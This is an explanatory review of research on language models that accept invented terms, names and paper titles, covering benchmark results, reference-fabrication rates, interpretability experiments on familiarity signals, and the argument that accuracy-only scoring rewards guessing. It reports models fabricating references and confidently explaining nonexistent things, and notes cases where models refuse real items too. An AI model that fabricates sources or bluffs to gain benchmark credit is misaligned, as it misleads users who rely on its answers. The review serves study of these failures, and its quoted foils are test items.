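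| Model | Answerable questions it answered | Unanswerable questions it answered | d′ | c, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.9% | 34.9% | 1.56 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.3% | 48.3% | 1.40 | 0.66 |
| Claude 2 | 91.9% | 56.9% | 1.22 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 82.5% | 46.2% | 1.03 | 0.42 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 90.6% | 74.9% | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Llama 2 7B (base) | 92.9% | 92.6% | 0.02 | 1.46 |

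Mistral was more reluctant than GPT-3.5 to answer questions in general, and its clearly lower d′ means it was worse at telling which ones had an answer. It refused slightly more of the unanswerable questions than GPT-3.5 did, but also twice as many of the ordinary ones. A ranking based only on refusals of unanswerable questions would put Mistral ahead.

The base version of Llama 2 7B, which had not had the extra training that turns a model into an assistant, hardly distinguished between the two kinds of question. With that training, its d′ rose to 0.62. This is still poor, but it suggests that a model can learn to decline more selectively without becoming larger.

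These d′ values are approximate because the unanswerable questions include those with false premises, and because a model can answer a question about a real thing without knowing the answer. On one set of answerable questions, GPT-4 was right only 53.7% of the time.

*From Loops to Oops* (2024) used a similar substitution to ask about invented people, replacing the subjects of real questions with plausible made-up names, including one for an anime creator. It also ended each prompt with the number 1, so that the model would continue with a list of answers. Because the list had already begun, the model had little room to say that the person didn't exist.

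### Foils that a model wrote

For *HypoTermQA*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2024) had GPT-3.5 invent the foils. They asked it for the 20 most popular topics on the internet, and then for 50 hypothetical terms on each topic, built from common words. GPT-3.5 often suggested terms that already existed, so the researchers searched Google for each term in quotation marks and dropped any that returned results, which left 790 of the 1,000.

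One of the remaining terms was "turbo-jump dribble". The researchers searched Wikipedia for real terms similar to each invented one and had GPT-3.5 write questions that connected the two. One such real term was "alley-oop", a basketball move. Control questions connected two real terms. About a third of the test's 19,508 questions contain an invented term.

A reply passed only if it used the real term correctly and did not accept the invented one. GPT-3.5 passed on 5.72% of the questions with an invented term, and Llama 2 70B passed on 5.64%. GPT-3.5 accepted the invented term or got the real one wrong in 89% of its replies, and left the invented term out in another 5%.

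The same version of GPT-3.5 had answered only 48% of the unanswerable questions in UnknownBench. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since HypoTermQA also penalizes mistakes about the real term, but GPT-3.5 made such mistakes in about 22% of the control questions, too few to explain a gap this large. The way the foils were made probably matters more. A fantasy name offers few clues to its meaning, whereas anyone who follows basketball can imagine a turbo-jump dribble. HypoTermQA also asks how the foil is related to a real term, which presupposes that both exist. Atir and colleagues found that people also claim to know more foils when familiar terms surround them, though the two effects may have different causes.

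The precise scores deserve little weight. Llama 2 70B judged the replies, and when the researchers labeled 180 of them by hand, they found that it had misjudged 6.66%, an error rate higher than the scores themselves. The researchers also tried more models on a sample with 60 invented-term questions, where ChatGPT came first with 11.67% (seven questions) and Orca 2 13B second with 8.33% (five questions).

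A phrase with no Google results is almost certainly not an established term, but it may still make sense. A model could therefore fail the test because it made a reasonable guess about what a turbo-jump dribble would look like.

### Models that answer one another's inventions

GPT-3.5 wrote the HypoTermQA foils, so they may have been unusually easy for language models to make sense of. The best evidence that this happens comes from *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024). The researchers had one model write multiple-choice questions about wholly made-up concepts and mark the "correct" answers, then gave the questions to another.

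The study covered 13 models from four families (GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3) and 17 college subjects, from mathematics to religion. For each subject, each model wrote 20 direct questions about concepts it had made up. It also wrote 20 context questions, each based on a textbook-style paragraph it had first written about an invented concept. This produced 8,840 questions in total. The answering model saw the question and four shuffled options, but not the paragraph.

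One question, written by Llama 3 8B, is how the "Fractal Permeability of QuarkNodes" relates to the energy density of a pair of particles. The options are that it is directly proportional, inversely proportional, inversely proportional to the square, or independent. Nothing in physics makes any of these right, but Llama 3 8B marked "directly proportional" as the correct answer.

| Method of answering | Direct questions | Context questions |
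|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Three of the researchers, guessing | 35% | 55% |
| Taking the answer that a model finds most predictable as text | 32–34% | 49–56% |
| Models answering normally | 54% | 86% |

The models agreed with the question's writer far more often than chance would predict. On direct questions, they agreed most often when the writer was the same model or one from the same family. This difference mostly disappeared on context questions, where some pairs of models agreed 96% of the time.

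Part of the agreement comes from clues in the questions. The researchers got 55% of the context questions right, even though they felt they were mostly guessing. In more than half of the context questions written by most models, the marked answer was the longest. These clues can't explain all of the agreement, because the models did much better than the people looking for clues, and better than simple rules such as choosing the most predictable text. But the people were AI researchers, and experts in each subject might have come closer to the models.

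Zhou and colleagues also tested other explanations. When a model wrote five questions in a row, agreement rose, and other models found the fifth question easier to answer than the first. Longer questions were also easier than short ones. The researchers suggest that models converge on similar material as they write, which would also explain why a paragraph of preparation helps so much. They acknowledge that the finding about length is only a correlation, and a longer question may just contain more clues.

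They also ran the test on older models. GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), did little better than chance. Mistral 7B did well despite being smaller, even in its base version. So neither size nor assistant training seems to produce the agreement. The researchers think the main cause is that newer models learn from very large, heavily overlapping collections of text, and some may also have learned from one another's output. This is plausible but not established, since GPT-NeoX may just have been bad at multiple-choice questions of any kind.

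Memory of the invented concepts is unlikely to explain the models' agreement. The researchers searched Google for the concepts and found nothing relevant for more than 90% of them. A few questions are about real phenomena, such as one by Mistral Large about quantum tunneling, but the models also agreed on invented stories. In one question, a model has to choose, with no story to consult, whether the message Sarah found hidden in an antique locket was map coordinates, an old photograph, a secret code or an apology. Models matched the question writer's choice on 54% of such direct questions and on 58% of those that the writer had based on a full story.

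These results suggest that models treat an invented term as meaningful because they have learned what real terms in a field are generally like. Their training text has no facts about QuarkNodes, but it describes many physical quantities, and quantities that rise in proportion to energy are common in textbooks. The words in the name and the form of the question are enough to make some answers more likely than others. Similarly, German survey respondents could form an opinion of the invented "Environmental Court" just from its name.

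The 54% and 86% don't measure overclaiming, because the prompt told the models to give only a letter, and a person given the same instruction would also pick one without believing in QuarkNodes. How often a model refused despite the instruction is a better guide. Claude 3 Opus answered only 44% of the direct questions but 87% of the context questions, so it refused less often when the inventions were more developed.

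The researchers then added a fifth option saying the concept does not exist. Models chose it less often for context questions than for direct ones. When the researchers showed the models the underlying paragraph and asked whether it described a real concept, they recognized the fiction much more often. This could mean that models can recognize a fictional concept but fail to apply that ability when answering a question about it. But the paragraph also contained more evidence than the question, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking directly.

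### Fake papers and fabricated references

A language model may describe an academic paper that doesn't exist when a user asks about it, or make one up when a user asks for references. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that GPT-4o gave a false title for the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, a real computer scientist.

A test of a language model matches the human test only when the user brings up the fake paper. The paper is then the foil, and the model should say it doesn't know it, just as a student should with "cholarine". When the user asks for references, there is no foil to reject, and the model should usually name a real paper. A model that fabricates one resembles a student who invents a source for an essay. That is a serious failing, but a person could do it without ever claiming to recognize an unfamiliar name.

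Few early studies asked models about fake papers. *ArxEval* (Sinha, Virk and colleagues, 2025) came fairly close. It scrambled the words in 528 real titles and asked 15 small open models to "tell me about this research paper". But it scored each reply by its similarity to the original paper's abstract, which rewards a model for working out which paper the user meant. A model that correctly said it knew of no paper with that title would probably score badly.

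Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, asked each model for five paper titles on each of 200 computer science topics and searched Bing for exact matches. They found no match for 46.8% of GPT-4's titles, 59.6% of ChatGPT's and 73.6% of GPT-3's. They then used the same titles in a recognition test, asking each model ten times whether a paper with a given title existed and recording the share of "yes" answers.

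GPT-4 could often tell its inventions from real papers. If we pick one real and one invented title at random, the real one would get the higher share of "yes" answers 88.7% of the time, counting ties as half. Assuming the two overlapping bell curves of the human questionnaire, we can convert this figure into d′:

d′ = √2 × z(0.887) ≈ 1.71

So GPT-4 produced many titles that its own answers would have cast doubt on if it had been asked about them. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that better ways of generating text might reduce fabrication without new training. However, none of their questions worked well for the smallest Llama 2 model.

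The researchers also asked the models who had written each paper. Models tended to name different authors each time for an invented title, but they could answer consistently if it closely resembled a real one. GPT-4 had made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and when asked three times who wrote it, it always named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*.

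### How often models fabricate references

The rates vary widely with the model and the task. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which 18% of GPT-4's references were fabricated, below the 46.8% from the same year. Walters and Wilder asked about a wide range of subjects rather than narrow computer science topics. The same review describes a 2025 analysis of 274,000 references that GPT-4o generated for 10,000 papers, of which 40–50% existed.

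Topaz, Zhang and colleagues published the most recent large comparison, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, in 2026. They removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without searching the web. They then searched four indexes of published work for every title the models gave. Fabricated references appeared in 55.4% of replies across all 26 models, and in 35.3% of replies from the five models released in 2026.

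Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2%, and Ministral 3B the highest, at 98.4%. But Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the requests, and 21.3% of the references it gave were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered and fabricated 13.0%. Opus 4.8 is therefore safer for a user who searches a database after a refusal, but may not be for one who keeps asking until a reference appears.

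A reference can have a real title and still get other details wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but it got the title, identifier, journal, year and authors all right in only 54.6% of its replies, compared with 48.1% for GPT-5.5. Across the models, the most common error was naming the correct first author but inventing the others.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, examined 69,557 references from ten models in four fields and found fabrication rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With a looser standard for matching a reference to a real paper, the rates fall to 9.3% for GPT-5-mini and 22.8% for Haiku 4.5, so many of the references first counted as fabricated were probably garbled versions of real ones. Naser also asked about the same topics without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 replies contained any. Models evidently don't add fake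 references to every answer, but this is little evidence of how they behave when someone needs a source.

Naser's other main finding was that a title given by only one model matched a real paper 16.5% of the time, while a title given by at least three models did so 95.6% of the time. Agreement between models is therefore good evidence that a paper exists, but in *Shared Imagination* it was no evidence that a term such as QuarkNodes was real. The likely reason is that two models can easily choose the same one of four options but are unlikely to invent the same title word for word. Topaz and colleagues similarly found that, for passages whose original reference was a published fabrication, models rarely reproduced that reference and generally made up a different one.

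### Compared with the human questionnaire

Most early tests of models had no familiarity scale. They recorded only whether a reply accepted the foil, so they could not distinguish a hesitant claim from a confident one. Liu and colleagues did ask models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, but a low rating could reflect doubt about the answer rather than about whether the thing exists. Agrawal and colleagues used the share of "yes" answers over ten attempts, which is closer to a familiarity rating but still differs from a person's single graded answer because it combines ten separate ones.

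The lack of real items is a bigger problem. One task in *HalluLens* (2025) asks about nonexistent animals, plants, medicines and products, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica", and measures how often the model accepts them. A model that denied the existence of everything it was asked about would get a perfect score. This worry is realistic because the Orca 2 models were better than others at rejecting HypoTermQA's invented terms but also denied more of the real ones. HypoTermQA's main score partly guards against this by requiring a model to accept the real term in the same question.

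Even a test with real items can be too easy if the foils look different from them. A model might spot many of UnknownBench's foils because they sound like names from a fantasy novel, which is less of a problem with the foils in the human questionnaire. So GPT-4's higher d′ (1.56 on UnknownBench, compared with about 0.52 for Paulhus's students) doesn't show that it was better than the students at recognizing the limits of its knowledge. Researchers have since tried to make foils more convincing. Jung and Gonen, for example, assembled theirs from pieces of real terms in the same field.

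## Why a model explains a term it has never met

A model that describes a "turbo-jump dribble" may have failed to detect that the term is unfamiliar, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases, so researchers have studied what happens inside the model as it processes the question.

### Signals for known and unknown names

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, and at each layer of processing, it produces a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. The individual numbers rarely mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few signals from a large dictionary:

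x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the list, each d is the fixed pattern of numbers for one signal, each a is how strongly that signal is active, and b is a constant. Most of the a's are zero, which makes it easier to work out what the active signals respond to.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this tool on Google's Gemma 2 models. They tested the models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then compared how often each signal was active on known and unknown names.

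Some signals were active almost only on known names, or almost only on unknown ones, across all four kinds of name. The best "unknown" signal responded to "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", while the best "known" signal responded to the real versions. The unknown signals were also more active on real songs released after the models' training data ended, so they don't specifically detect things that don't exist.

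To test whether the signals affect replies, the researchers turned them up by adding a multiple of the pattern to the model's numbers:

new x = x + αd

They asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown names of each kind, and it declined some of them without any intervention. Turning up the unknown signal raised refusals to almost 100%. Turning up the known signal reduced refusals slightly, and preventing the model from producing the unknown signal reduced them a great deal. For example, the model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when the known signal was turned up. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

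The signals came from the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, but they also affected whether the chat model refused to answer. This suggests that a model learns to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones while learning to predict text, and that assistant training later connects this distinction to refusing.

Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism behind this effect. Certain components of the model normally attend to a name and move facts about it to the position where the answer begins. These components attended less to unknown names, and strengthening the signal that marks a name as unknown reduced their attention even to known names.

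The signals had much less influence when the researchers asked Gemma 2 directly, "Are you sure you know" a given player or film. The model leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names. Turning up the known signal for these names made it lean slightly further toward "yes", and turning up the unknown signal for known names made it lean less. This question is the nearest equivalent to the human familiarity rating, so the recognition signal may affect a model's claim to know a name less than it affects the model's decision to answer a question about that name.

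### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, decides whether to answer. They asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name the model did not know, and Claude apologized and said it could find no record of him. When they removed the chat format and had the model complete a sentence about his sport, it wrote "pickleball". The refusal in the chat seems to arise in four steps:

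1. The chat format activates "can't answer" signals, so refusing is the default.
2. A name activates "unknown name" signals, which strengthen the refusal.
3. If the name is familiar, like Michael Jordan's, "known entity" signals suppress both of these.
4. With the refusal suppressed, other signals settle the answer, such as basketball.

When the researchers turned up the known-entity signals in the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they turned the corresponding signals down in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

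This default can fail when a name is familiar but the model doesn't know the fact in question. When Claude was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the known-entity signals, and turning them down far enough made Claude decline. Claude declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

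Claude's mistake about Karpathy isn't overclaiming, because both the man and the paper exist. But an invented term made of familiar words could plausibly lead to the same kind of mistake. "Delta Air" and "train crash" are both familiar, so a model might be less likely to refuse to explain them together, even though the combination is new. The experiments with Batkin and Karpathy don't test this.

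The four steps also leave much unexplained. Strengthening the unknown-name signals did not make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions that did work often had to be much stronger than the signals normally are.

Fame alone does not make errors more likely either. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions about scientists and found fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. One GPT configuration had an error rate of 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. The more likely cause is a learned link between a particular person and something like an award or a university. Claude's choice of Karpathy fits this explanation, since he is known for work in the same field as the paper.

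### Models that answer anyway

Some models still answer even when their internal activity clearly distinguishes an invented name from a famous one. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four versions of Bielik, a Polish model, on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. A simple measure of the model's activity before it answers ranks a random famous name as more familiar than a random invented one at least 95% of the time. For obscure names against invented ones, the figure is only 65% to 82%.

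In terms of d′, which we also used for GPT-4's invented paper titles, 95% is about 2.3, and 65% to 82% is about 0.5 to 1.3. The activity therefore shows whether a name is familiar much better than whether it exists.

The replies hardly reflected even that. Bielik declined to answer in only two of its 2,520 replies about athletes, though two thirds of those replies were about obscure or invented ones. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged refusals. But Gemma-4-12B, a newer Google model, received the same prompt and declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes.

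Brzezinka then adjusted the familiarity signal in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026). The table shows how often Gemma-4-12B declined to say who an athlete was.

| Athletes | No change | Pushed toward "familiar" | Pushed toward "unfamiliar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Real but obscure | 81% | 0% | – |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | – |

When pushed toward "familiar", the model wrote fluent biographies of athletes who don't exist. Random pushes of the same strength garbled the text and never produced a refusal, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect. But Brzezinka applied the push throughout the reply, whereas a model would normally have to detect that a name is unfamiliar before it starts writing. The experiment therefore shows that the signal can control refusals, but doesn't establish that it normally does.

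Gemma-4's refusals also depended on the subject. It declined 52% to 64% of the time when asked about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time when asked about real cities. The pattern looks more like learned caution about biographies than a simple response to unfamiliar names.

The largest Bielik model and two models from other families, Qwen3 and PLLuM, never declined in 1,600 answers each. In all of them, a classifier trained on the model's activity could separate real names from invented ones fairly well (86% to 93% on the same random-pair measure). Spelling may explain part of this, because letter patterns alone reached 79%. The models also may not use the signal that the classifier detects. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports a similar split on little-known people, with some models often declining and others always producing a confident biography.

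Refusing may not be the default in every model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. It declined only questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all its refusals began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

Kazei searched a dictionary of 32,768 signals and found one that produced this opening, but none that marked an answer as made up. Qwen3-1.7B therefore appears to answer unless something triggers a refusal, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default. Kazei groups Gemma 2 with Claude, but this is less certain. Gemma 2 declined much less often once it could no longer produce the unknown signal, which suggests that its refusals also need a trigger.

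Replies that opened with a refusal often went on to give an answer anyway. When Kazei pushed Qwen toward refusing on a sample of questions it had previously answered wrongly, 97% of its replies opened with refusal words, but only 30% ended as refusals. Pushing Qwen in the opposite direction left 93% of correct answers correct but turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, so suppressing refusals mostly produced guesses rather than revealing hidden knowledge.

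The difference in defaults probably comes from the later stages of training. Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B all got 30% to 32% of the questions right. When they failed to answer a question about recent events correctly, Llama declined 97.5% of the time, Gemma less often, and Qwen only about a third of the time. Llama 3's developers had trained it to decline questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, but Kazei found no such step in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. This comparison doesn't establish the cause, because it covers only three small models that differ in many other ways, and the questions were about real events rather than foils.

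### How a name and a question supply an answer

Once a model starts to answer, the question provides some of the content. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the word "sport" activated a general pathway that favored naming a sport, whoever the question was about. A second pathway led specifically from Michael Jordan to basketball, but the model had no such pathway for Michael Batkin. When the researchers suppressed the model's refusal to answer about Batkin, the question still led it to name a sport but didn't determine which one.

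Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example with even less context. They asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. The question presupposes that it stands for something, and each chatbot supplied a name: ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which doesn't fit the letters.

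An invented term made of real words offers much more. Consider the question "What does annualized credit mean?" The form of the question calls for a definition, so a likely opening is "Annualized credit refers to". "Credit" makes words about lending more likely, and "annualized" makes a yearly rate more likely. The model can then continue with "the yearly cost of a loan", which is a sensible phrase in a finance textbook. It doesn't need any memory of the term to write this, and each word it writes makes a coherent continuation easier. (This is a simplified account, as researchers have not traced a definition of this kind signal by signal.)

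A foil can also look authentic because it follows a strict naming pattern. Helmholtz HZI's *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy* notes that microbe species names have such a regular format that a well-made fake can mislead a model and sometimes a human reader.

Research on people also distinguishes missing knowledge from misleading context. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for errors that probably come from absent or inaccessible memory, and "semantic illusion" for errors in which the context makes a wrong answer seem to fit. In the standard human example of a semantic illusion, people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, and many answer "two" although they know that the ark was Noah's. An invented term can involve both problems, because there is nothing to remember and the question suggests an answer.

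### Why training can reward a guess

These mechanisms don't explain why developers end up with models that guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Kalai and three colleagues, attributes the guessing to how developers train and score models.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but a birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has never seen someone's birthday can only guess. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by relating writing a true statement to the easier task of recognizing one:

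error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements ÷ false statements) − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the model's probabilities would lead to wrong true-or-false labels, given an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. The last term, δ, measures how poorly those probabilities match the training text, and is usually small after this stage.

For an unseen birthday, the model can do no better than chance, so the misclassification rate is 0.5. If we ignore δ and replies such as "I don't know", one true date and 364 false ones give an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, as we would expect from picking a date at random. By a related result, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. An invented term doesn't appear in the training text at all, but we can't use these results to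 predict how often a model will accept one.

Later training should teach the model to decline, but developers also judge models by benchmarks, most of which reward only correct answers. Of ten popular benchmarks that the 2025 paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. If p is the chance of being right and L is the number of points lost for a wrong answer, the expected score from answering is

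p − (1 − p) × L

Suppose a model gives a term a 90% chance of being real and would explain a real term correctly 60% of the time. Its explanation then has a 54% chance of being right (0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54).

| Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score from answering | Score from abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.54 | 0 |
| 3 points | 0.54 − 0.46 × 3 = −0.84 | 0 |

In general, answering raises the expected score only if p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is 75% when a mistake loses three points. When mistakes lose no points, answering raises the expected score however doubtful the term is. If the chance that the term is real were only 0.1, an explanation would still earn 0.06 points on average.

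A test could also award a point for saying that a foil doesn't exist. In the example, denying the term would earn 0.1 points on average, compared with 0.54 for explaining it. Denial is the better choice only when the chance that the term is real is below 62.5%. Such a test would discourage a model from explaining implausible foils but not convincing ones.

The 2026 article illustrates this scoring with results from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined more often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a comparison by accuracy alone would favor o4-mini, which guessed more.

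Kalai and colleagues also told four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) how the test would reward abstaining. The models declined more often when the instructions favored caution. But when the scoring was equivalent to losing three or nine points per error, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question. They still guessed too often despite knowing the rules, so misplaced confidence contributes as well.

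This is good evidence that common benchmarks favor guessing and that models adjust to stated rules, but it doesn't show how much of their guessing comes from the benchmarks. Researchers could test that by training copies of the same model under different scoring rules and asking each copy about the same foils.

### Do people and models overclaim for the same reasons?

The causes that psychologists have proposed for people match those in models to very different degrees.

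| Cause | In people | In language models | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken familiarity | A foil seems like a term they have met | A recognition signal treats an unknown name as known | Experiments on the signal; indirect evidence about human memory |
| Guessing from parts | They infer a meaning from the name | Word parts and the question make some answers likelier | Similar behavior |
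| Reward for answering | They exaggerate to get a job or a better mark | Scoring favors guesses over abstention | Experiments on people; partly a theoretical argument for models |
| Self-inference | Feeling expert suggests that they know the term | No established counterpart | – |
| Vanity | They want to think well of themselves | No established counterpart | – |

People and models are most alike in overclaiming when a made-up term seems familiar. The evidence about models is in one way better, because researchers can strengthen a model's recognition signal and see the model invent a biography, but they can't directly alter a person's memory to make "cholarine" seem familiar. In both cases, a signal of familiarity helps determine whether an answer follows. This similarity in function doesn't show that a model has a *feeling* of familiarity, or that its signal works like human memory.

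Bielik's activity did mark the invented names as unfamiliar, so its answers are more like the opinions that Germans gave about invented organizations. Those opinions became much rarer when the survey offered a "don't know" button. A model that was rarely trained to decline might likewise answer despite a clear sign that the name is new. The survey did not measure whether the names seemed familiar, so the two cases are known to be alike only in behavior.

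Guessing a term's meaning from its parts looks similar in people and models, since both respond more readily to foils with meaningful names, such as the "Environmental Court" and the "turbo-jump dribble". However, people may know they are guessing, and we can't tell from a model's fluent definition whether anything inside the model marked it as a guess. Kazei's search found no such mark in Qwen3-1.7B, though a search with a single dictionary could easily miss one.

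Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams because a blank answer earns nothing. Guessing improves the expected score in both cases, but a student usually decides to bluff during the exam, whereas much of a model's tendency to guess may have formed in training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also points out that the people who rate models' answers often prefer fluent, confident replies to hedged ones, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to sound sure. Its answers can then look like an attempt to impress, but they are not evidence of vanity, which would require something like a self-image that the model protects or improves.

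Self-inference has good experimental support in people, but the signals in Gemma 2 and Claude respond to particular names, not to how much the model knows about a field. The equivalent of self-inference in a model would be a signal for general knowledge of a field, such as finance. Strengthening that signal would have to make the model accept more invented finance terms as real without affecting how it responds to invented biology terms.

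## How often models accept invented terms in 2025 and 2026, and what lowers the rate

Jung and Gonen, who first released PhantomBench in June 2026, used software to build its invented terms from pieces of real ones. To make a technical term, the software first blends real words, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" can become "entermolecule". It then replaces half of the words in an existing term with blends, which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". Names of events and creative works often combine a stock phrase with something more specific. For these, the software joins a common phrase to rarer words from the same category, such as "Battle for" and "Wagner" for a historical event, or "Methods in" and "Intelligent Human" for a conference.

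The 62,411 foils left after a search of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text consist of 36,901 terms and 25,510 names, in 17 categories. About half are medical, but Jung and Gonen weight each category equally in their averages, so 300 invented natural disasters count as much as 28,347 terms from the largest medical set.

Two fluent English speakers rated a sample of invented items and rare real ones. They rated the invented terms about as plausible and specific as the real terms, but invented names as less specific than real ones (2.6 compared with 3.6 on a five-point scale). The result for terms is weak evidence because the sample was small and the raters hardly agreed on which terms were plausible.

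Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether each reply abstains. On a sample of 120 replies, its judgments matched those of four human annotators about as well as the annotators' judgments matched one another.

### What six small models did

Jung and Gonen ran the full test on six widely used models that anyone can download. The table shows the share of replies in which the model did not abstain.

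| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% | 73.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% | 16.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% | 7.3% |

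Gemma 3 raises the overall average from 10.2% to 16.2% for existence and from 22.8% to 33.4% for meaning. It also did much worse than its predecessor, Gemma 2, so newer models do not necessarily do better.

Llama probably accepted more foils than its rates for dates and places suggest, since a reply can count as abstention while accepting that the foil exists. The question about meaning is a better guide, since a model can hardly explain a term without accepting that it exists. On a smaller set of terms, questions about a term's uses, its related concepts or the origin of its name also drew more false answers than questions about dates and places. Jung and Gonen suggest that such questions allow a wider range of plausible answers.

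The rate also depended on the kind of foil. The six models gave an explanation 47% of the time on average when asked what invented diseases such as "hemophilia lymphoma" meant. The average was 22% for a set of medical foils that includes blended words such as "Airsicol" and "Clutterine", and all six models explained these foils less often than the invented diseases, probably because a name like "Clutterine" offers fewer clues to a meaning.

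Across all the foils, models also more often accepted those that resembled the real term they came from and those to which a language model would assign a higher probability as text. Both correlations are only about .2, so plausibility explains a small part of why models accept some foils and reject others.

Three recent tests, PhantomBench, HalluLens and BullshitBench, have models reply in their own words instead of giving ratings. Having a model rate the 150 items of the human questionnaire on the same scale from 0 to 6 would allow a closer comparison with people. It would also show whether familiar neighbors make a model accept more foils, as they do with people.

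### Newer, larger and reasoning models

For other models, Jung and Gonen used a subset of 1,060 terms and 1,200 names. The only commercial models in this group are four versions of Google's Gemini. The group also includes GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, but not Claude or the models that OpenAI sells.

| Model | Invented terms: existence | Invented terms: meaning | Invented names: existence | Invented names: meaning |
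|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% | 10.4% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 14.2% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 8.7% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 9.0% | 30.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 4.7% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4% | 67.0% | 15.2% | 66.8% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash explained far fewer invented names than 2.5 Flash, but 3.6 Flash explained nearly as many as 2.5 Flash. Version 3.6 also explained more invented terms than either of the other two.

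The last two models in the table write out their reasoning before they answer. They rarely said that a foil existed when asked directly, yet they explained more than half of the foils when asked what the terms meant. Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more, which may be true, but they did not test the same models without reasoning training, so something else about these two models could be responsible.

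More reasoning seemed to help GPT-OSS. It explained 54.8% of the invented terms at the low reasoning setting and 41.0% at the medium setting. But these figures leave out replies that hit the length limit before reaching an answer, and at the medium setting only 80% of replies about the meaning of terms finished. If every unfinished reply had ended by accepting the invented term, the rate would be 52.5%, and the improvement would nearly disappear. For questions about where a term came from, only a quarter of replies finished, which is too few to support any conclusion.

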